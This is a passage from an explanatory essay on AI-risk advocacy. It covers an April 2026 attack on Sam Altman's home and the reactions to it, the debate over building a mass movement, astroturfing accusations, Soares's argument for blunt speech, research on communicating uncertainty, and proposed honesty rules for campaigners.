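They can lower the risk by finding Republican and Democratic sponsors before announcing a bill and by having a conservative explain it to conservatives. They should also avoid sounding more certain than they are. The *AI scares* essay gives the example of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who may have reasons for saying that humanity is 99% likely to be doomed under certain assumptions. Most people will decide he is crazy without hearing the assumptions. In a debate divided by party, opponents would gladly use that number to represent the whole argument.

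### Violence

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he had threatened to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. According to The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s San Francisco*, the federal complaint describes a document he was carrying, which discussed "our impending extinction", named technology leaders and advocated violence.

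WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that in May the defendant denied state charges of attempted murder and attempted arson. He also faces federal charges. His public defender said that he had been in a mental health crisis, did not want to hurt anyone and had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI. On 8 July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026). No court had by then ruled on whether he carried out the attack or why.

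Groups that warn about AI condemned the attack at once. Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, saying that violence and intimidation have no place in the conversation about AI. PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had no role in the group but had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous".

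A warning could lead to an attack, because someone who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone might decide that killing them is the lesser evil. The document, if prosecutors have described it accurately, is evidence of such reasoning. But millions of people have heard the same warnings without attacking anyone, and illness may have mattered more than any argument. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026) reports that Altman suggested another influence, a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker* that week. He also wrote that fear of AI was justified but that people should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home charged*.

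Two days after the attack, someone fired a shot from a car outside Altman's home. Police arrested two people, who reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama. Nothing in these reports links them to fear of AI either, so the shooting should not count as a second example.

Transformer found that people who work on AI risk professionally condemned the firebombing, while many social media users cheered. Some of those who cheered had reacted the same way when Luigi Mangione was accused of killing the head of a health insurer in 2024. Anger at rich executives may have mattered more to them than any theory about superintelligence. Some violent posts are also insincere. Investigators have linked a group funded by the industry's supporters to an account that posed as an AI doomer and posted threats.

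Transformer argues that organised politics gives angry people something better to do than attack someone. Its evidence is the climate movement, which has warned the public of existential stakes for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. This is encouraging, but the comparison is loose. Climate change is slow and has millions of causes, whereas people who warn about AI often name a handful of individuals and say there are only a few years left. Contact with a peaceful group also didn't prevent the attack, if Moreno-Gama carried it out. That doesn't refute the argument, though, because posting on a forum doesn't give someone a job to do or colleagues who notice when they are in trouble.

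The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) parted ways with John Sherman after his remark about burning down the labs surfaced, saying that the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. There is no evidence that his remark led anyone to violence. CAIS's decision still makes sense, because an audience of thousands may include someone who takes a figure of speech literally.

Communicators can easily take other precautions. They can say that violence is wrong and would not work, since a company would replace its chief executive within days and the attack would discredit everyone who had raised the alarm. They can direct anger at decisions and laws, and refuse to share home addresses. Anyone who runs a forum needs to decide in advance how to respond to worrying messages, including how to get help for a member who seems unwell.

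### Which harms are documented?

The table sorts these harms by how strong the evidence is that warnings about AI cause them, not by how severe they would be.

| Harm | Standing | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attracting builders | Documented | Founders' own words, though nobody knows how much sooner AI arrived as a result |
| Encouraging a race | Plausible | Clear incentives and similar reasoning from politicians, but both countries were competing already |
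| Splitting the public by party | Plausible | A gap on speed and on a pause, but no proof that warnings caused it |
| Violence | Plausible | One attack and a document about extinction, but no finding by a court on the motive |
| Losing credibility | Speculative so far | Evidence from tornadoes, but the warnings of 2023 did not stop people listening in 2026 |
| Making people feel helpless | Speculative | No test of apocalyptic messages by FrameWorks, and other experiments point the other way |

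A race between governments is only a plausible result of raising the alarm, but it deserves the most caution because it would be harder to undo than a failed forecast. Campaigners can recover from a forecast that fails, while two governments that have each decided to get superintelligence first would find it very hard to stop. Word choice therefore matters most in private briefings for officials, where a single listener may control a budget or an army.

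## Should the case be made to everyone, and how bluntly?

People worried about AI disagree on whether to make their case to the whole public or mainly to experts and officials. They also disagree on whether to say outright that AI could kill everyone or to start with something milder. These are separate disputes, since a campaigner can be blunt or cautious with either audience.

### The case against a mass movement

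Two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, Leicht urged donors in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* to stay away from attempts to organise the public. He argues that loss of control is too complicated an issue to draw mass protests, so a movement would have to recruit people with other complaints about AI, such as lost jobs, environmental damage or the power of technology companies.

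Movements hold together around a few fixed demands, and members tend to treat a change of demand as betrayal. But experts keep changing their minds about which rules would help. A movement built in 2023 around stopping AI development at the level of GPT-4 would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. It would also struggle to tell whether it was succeeding. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can observe whether the risk of extinction is falling. Leicht expects people with more popular causes to take over such a movement and drop catastrophic risk from its agenda.

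Leicht also thinks that organising the public would make existing public support count for less. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and he credits this to senators' belief that the opposition was genuine. A politician cares little about the votes of 5,000 protesters but takes their protest as a sign of what many other people think. If donors recruited the protesters, the protest is a much weaker sign. And because protest groups and research organisations often share donors, the protesters' worst moments would damage the research organisations' experts.

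Later events have weakened parts of Leicht's argument. Leicht cites the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, whose party, UKIP, faded after the 2016 referendum, as a movement that could not transfer its energy to a new demand. But Nigel Farage, UKIP's former leader, later gathered many of the same voters around immigration, and his new party led British opinion polls for much of 2025. Leicht also wrote that AI safety had no goal as ambitious as leaving the EU. A ban on superintelligence is such a goal, and since September 2026 campaigners in both Washington and London have had a bill to rally behind.

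### Has catastrophic risk dropped off the agenda?

In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute coordinated a Pro-Human AI Declaration, whose signatories included Steve Bannon, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several faith groups. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports that the declaration's 34 principles fall under five themes, including keeping humans in charge. The measures it lists are a ban on legal personhood for AI, labels on AI-generated content and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said at the time that superintelligence could replace every human job. Someone who read only this coverage might not learn that he also fears human extinction.

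Six months later, Bernie Sanders moved the other way, proposing a permanent ban on superintelligence with Greg Casar rather than keeping to jobs and billionaires. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, reports that many on the left dismiss alarm about AI as "criti-hype", an exaggeration that benefits technology companies. Sanders and Bannon headlined a "pro-human" event that month, with Jacob Coxon also on the programme, according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*.

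So far, the best-known populists have taken up the most extreme concern instead of dropping it. A harder test will come when Congress bargains over a bill. If a law on chatbots and data centres passes without any clause on superintelligence, Leicht will have predicted the outcome correctly, though lobbyists could produce the same result without a movement's help. Researchers could partly separate the two explanations by comparing state bills that broad coalitions promoted with those that only experts promoted.

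### The case for organising everyone

Alex McCoy, who then led the left coalition at Humans First, told Transformer that experts cannot win alone. He argues that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that its laws will reflect whichever groups have organised. In his view, persuasion will never match the industry's money, so people worried about catastrophe need allies with votes. He sees jobs, surveillance, children and data centres as "symptoms" of the same problem, which is that a small group of unaccountable billionaires is gathering power. John Sherman favours a similar strategy for a different reason. His main concern is extinction, and he calls the other issues "side roads" to it.

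Sherman has also answered Leicht directly, objecting that no small group in San Francisco has the right to decide who hears about a threat to other people's families. He added that people believe their neighbours far more than experts. Leicht replied that he has nothing against people joining the debate, only against building a movement strategically, and that nobody needs to build one if the public cares as much as Sherman says.

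People can worry about something for years without acting on it, as most people who worry about AI have done. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK offers British abolitionism as a model. That movement began with a few people who formed a committee in 1787 and built public support alongside their work in Parliament. Parliament banned the slave trade 20 years later, which is a long time for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

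McCoy may be wrong that Congress is bound to act. Americans have worried about online privacy for more than two decades, and by 2025 Congress had not passed a general privacy law. His claim that laws reflect what organised groups want is easier to test, by tracing the clauses of AI bills back to the groups that asked for them.

Someone like Sherman should examine McCoy's diagnosis most carefully. If the government took over the AI companies and made them answer to voters, it would solve the problem McCoy describes, but people could still lose control of a publicly owned superintelligence, just as they could of a private one. Sherman and McCoy can work together as long as the proposed remedy is to restrain private companies, but they might disagree about a remedy that only changed who owned them.

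They would also need to trust the public's judgement. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that a broad alliance would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" with a bad understanding of the situation, and mentioned the argument over data centres' water use. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks experts underestimate what the public can grasp. Researchers could test this by giving randomly chosen citizens a few days of balanced briefings and then checking what they understood. PauseAI US avoids part of the problem by admitting anyone who supports its proposals, whatever their reasons. This should keep its demands from drifting, even if its members worry about very different things.

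Rogers and Leicht are closer on disruptive protest than they first appear. Social Change Lab credits Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, with making home insulation a prominent issue, even though the public disliked the roadblocks. More moderate groups then won changes in policy. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if the public sees the two as clearly distinct, but he doubts the public would see them that way in AI safety. Pollsters could test this by asking people about a moderate group before and after a radical one protests.

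### Humans First and the charge of astroturfing

Opponents have already made the accusation Leicht feared. Humans First began as a bipartisan project. Its first employees were staff from the Center for AI Safety, which also gave it a start-up loan. In 2026 it chose to organise only conservatives, under the Republican activist Amy Kremer, and its progressive staff left. McCoy says on his personal website, *Alexander McCoy*, that he helped found a successor called Irreplaceable.

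The Dossier, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, took the change as proof that the movement had been fake from the start. After protests against data centres in July, Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) repeated a Fox News report that Green Party figures had helped organise the protests and that few people attended the five Fox checked.

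Both accounts are partisan, and a new group may draw small crowds whoever pays for it. But the loan and the first employees are real weaknesses for a group that calls itself a grassroots movement. So far, there is no sign that politicians discounted genuine concern as a result. Members of Congress were alarmed about AI in September, two months after the protests, though the break-in at Hugging Face may have outweighed any doubts about who organised the protests. To isolate the effect, researchers could show legislative staff the same batch of letters, tell a random half of the staff that a donor-funded group had organised them, and ask all the staff how many other voters they think agree with the letters.

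A broad coalition has other drawbacks. Spitfire News criticised Humans First from the left because one of the group's organisers had praised an AI framework by Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had suggested that a child-safety bill would protect children from becoming transgender. McCoy has said the work brings "weird bedfellows". Splitting into a conservative and a progressive organisation avoids some of these quarrels. It may also be more effective in Washington because, as a reader of Transformer pointed out, a purely left-wing movement is not going to persuade a right-wing administration.

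### Coalition-building or concealment?

Suppose a campaigner whose greatest fear is that AI will cause human extinction speaks at a town meeting about the noise from a planned data centre. She is building a coalition if she thinks the noise is a real problem and is open about what worries her most, but she is using her neighbours if she doesn't care about the noise and only hopes that a delay will slow AI down.

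Most cases are less clear, but it helps to imagine the developer offering to build a sound barrier and pay part of the town's electricity bills. The neighbours might well accept. If a campaigner would still urge them to refuse, for a reason she has never mentioned, she has been hiding something they needed to know.

McCoy does fairly well on this point. He has said publicly that people should address surveillance and other present harms, and that doing so does not detract from governing the most advanced AI. Sherman tells journalists that extinction is his main concern, but a parent who met him through a campaign about chatbots and children might never read those interviews.

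Leicht's own alternative is open to the charge of concealment. He recommends narrow groups like Encode, which he says made progress by combining its identity as a youth organisation with work on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. He also thinks a scandal elsewhere in AI safety would hurt such groups less, because the public would not see them as mainly concerned with AI safety. The approach is honest if, as he requires, the group can credibly claim to speak for young people, artists or workers. If donors worried about extinction set up the group to borrow those people's appeal, it would be less honest than a march that openly warned of extinction.

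A technology founder's forum post, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, recommends opening with concrete harms close to home because they move people to act. A speaker who follows that advice can still mention extinction in the third sentence. The more successful script in the Engagious dial tests followed the same order. Seismic's advice to avoid mentioning extinction suits a speaker who mainly cares about jobs, but it is harder to defend for one whose main concern is extinction.

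### Soares's case for courage

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that people who fear superintelligence make a mistake, even tactically, when they avoid the subject with officials and talk about dangers they consider more respectable. He recalls a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest concern his companions raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were much bigger and included superintelligence wiping out humanity, starting perhaps within three years.

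Soares argues that speakers who stick to a lesser worry waste the meeting and may seem to be hiding something. His example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to name the threat of extinction and propose rules to match. In his view, the bill did little more than require annual safety reports. That understates the bill, which would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. He thinks politicians saw it as an attempt to capture a normal industry, because people who believed that everyone might die would have asked for much more than reports.

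A friend who helped write the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have become law. Soares admits that the veto is consistent with both views. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law that makes the developers of the most powerful models publish safety plans and report serious incidents, so the friend was probably right about what could pass. Soares might not mind, since he recalled in the forum discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that he had expected a blunter bill to have less chance of passing but a better effect on the public conversation.

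Soares's main evidence is how people responded to his book before publication. He and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares also reports that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and that few of the famous people they emailed without an introduction replied. Five out of seven is impressive for such a stark book, but the sample is small, and nobody sent a milder book to similar people for comparison. ControlAI's success in briefing politicians openly about extinction is better evidence, but it also lacks a comparison. The group could open a random half of its first emails with extinction and the rest with misuse, and compare how many politicians agree to meet.

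Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in the same discussion that officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares answered that the welcome he got from congressional staff in 2023 had already persuaded him that the world was ready for a book, and that blunt speakers were partly responsible for the change since then. More members of Congress wanted to hear from Soares in the autumn of 2026, but only after AI agents had attacked a real company, so their interest doesn't settle the disagreement.

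Soares uses "courage" to mean naming the real problem, not being rude or pretending to be certain. He is happy for a speaker to begin with "you don't have to agree with me, Mr. Senator". One commenter, who didn't believe that everyone would die, thought people could be just as direct in saying that the risk is real and society should do more about it. Shlegeris objected to treating the danger as obvious when the audience may disagree, because listeners may think the speaker takes them for idiots, and they lose an easy chance to ask why. Another commenter, speaking for people who put the risk at about 25%, felt unable to simply demand that AI development stop, because some ways of stopping could make things worse. The commenter drew a comparison with Iranian leftists who were sure that the Shah's regime had to go but had no control over what replaced it.

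### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Studies of other subjects suggest that speakers lose little trust when they use numbers to show how uncertain they are. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with nearly 5,800 people, one of them on the BBC News website. People read facts such as an unemployment figure, with or without a note on how uncertain it was. A numerical range hardly reduced their trust in the figure or its source, but a vague remark that the true number might be higher or lower reduced it more.

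Vague words also mean different things to different people. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) showed people sentences from reports by the UN's climate science panel, which uses "very likely" for a chance above 90%. Readers typically took the phrase to mean a considerably lower chance, even when they could look up the panel's definition.

Most of this research concerns facts that experts can measure, whereas the chance of an AI catastrophe is a disputed forecast. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020) reviewed the research on uncertainty in science communication and found that error ranges and probabilities usually did no harm, but that news of experts disagreeing often did. An honest description of AI risk has to mention such disagreement, so it probably reduces trust somewhat.

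One-sided writing can also persuade people who distrust it. John Kerr and colleagues (2022) gave Britons either a persuasive text about nuclear power or a balanced one. People rated the persuasive text less trustworthy but were more likely to vote for nuclear power after reading it. A campaigner with a vote next week might therefore choose the one-sided text, while an organisation that needs people to believe it for ten years should choose the balanced one. Readers who started out neutral or opposed trusted the balanced text more, and they are usually the people a campaign still has to persuade.

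Confidence helps a speaker until listeners catch a mistake. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) found that mock jurors believed a confident witness more than a hesitant one, but believed the confident witness less once both turned out to be wrong about a detail. Listeners can't find out whether a forecast of extinction is wrong in time for that to help them, so an overconfident speaker may keep an advantage that a witness would lose. They can, however, check the same speaker's predictions about jobs or cyberattacks.

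### One warning in three wordings

A speaker could put the same warning in any of these ways:

- "AI will kill us all."
- "Some experts believe that advanced AI could potentially pose serious risks to humanity."
- "In a 2023 survey, half of AI researchers put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more."

The slogan fits on a placard and makes the stakes clear. But it is worded as a certainty. A speaker who puts the chance at 10% would be saying something they don't believe, and couldn't answer a listener who asked how they knew. Yudkowsky and Soares believe something close to it, so they could use it more honestly, though their book's title begins with an "if" that the slogan leaves out.

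A hedged warning about AI risk is comfortable to give because nobody can refute it. It is true whether the chance of disaster is one in a million or nine in ten, so listeners learn almost nothing about how worried to be. It may offend nobody on a committee, but it gives them no reason to act soon. Soares would call it cowardly coming from anyone who thinks the danger is large.

Giving a number and a source lets listeners check the claim and compare the risk with others they know. Silver's *It's time to come to grips with AI* puts the expert consensus at 5 to 10 percent. Estimates depend on how the question is worded, and one survey of researchers got a median answer of 10 percent when it asked specifically about humans failing to control AI. A claim with a number and a source is too long for a placard, and a sceptic can point out that most of the researchers invited to take part in the survey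 did not reply.

Giving a number may reassure people who had guessed a higher one, as the AI Impacts polls suggested. That is a problem only if the speaker wants to cause as much alarm as possible, rather than give people an accurate picture. Some listeners also distrust any appeal to a small chance of a huge disaster, because they have heard so many. "One in 20" may work better with them than "a small chance", and the speaker could add that few people would board a plane with a one in 20 chance of crashing.

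The survey sentence still doesn't reveal what the speaker thinks. Someone with Soares's views could say, "I think superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill us. Most AI researchers put the risk much lower, often at 5% or 10%, and I think even that is far too high." This is as plain as Soares asks, and it acknowledges disagreement as openly as his critics want. It takes about ten seconds to say, so it suits an interview or a meeting with a senator better than a banner.

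### Rules that both camps could accept

In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok proposed that anyone tempted to deceive should ask whether they could defend the deception publicly to reasonable people. A campaigner can similarly ask whether a message would still work if the audience knew who had paid for it and why. Leicht, McCoy and Soares all have reason to accept this test. Leicht wants to protect experts' credibility, McCoy needs allies who will not leave when they discover a hidden motive, and Soares thinks people notice evasion anyway. Four rules follow from the test.

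Campaigners should say only what they believe, though they may choose which true point to make first and leave out whatever doesn't matter to the decision. They may not, for example, repeat a claim about data centres that they know is false, even if it would bring many more people to a meeting.

Groups should name their sponsors where the audience will see the names, including anyone who lent money or staff to get the group started. Opponents will use this information, but they may well find it in public records anyway, and then they can say the group hid it.

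Campaigners should state their main reason in the same speech, video or leaflet as their demand, though it need not come first. A union organiser who mainly cares about jobs can campaign on jobs alone. Someone who mainly fears extinction could say, "My biggest worry is that we lose control of these systems altogether, but you don't have to share it to want this law."

Finally, campaigners should correct errors in public, which is hardest when the error helps their side. The forum post *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that "well actually" replies to people worried about data centres do AI safety more harm than good, because they sound like experts talking down to the masses. That is a good reason not to lecture a neighbour at a town meeting, but a campaign should still correct its own errors where they appeared, such as in a leaflet. It can also refuse to repeat its allies'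 errors, and raise them with those allies privately before correcting them in public. Corrections can be popular, as Avisha NessAiver's video about data centres and water showed.
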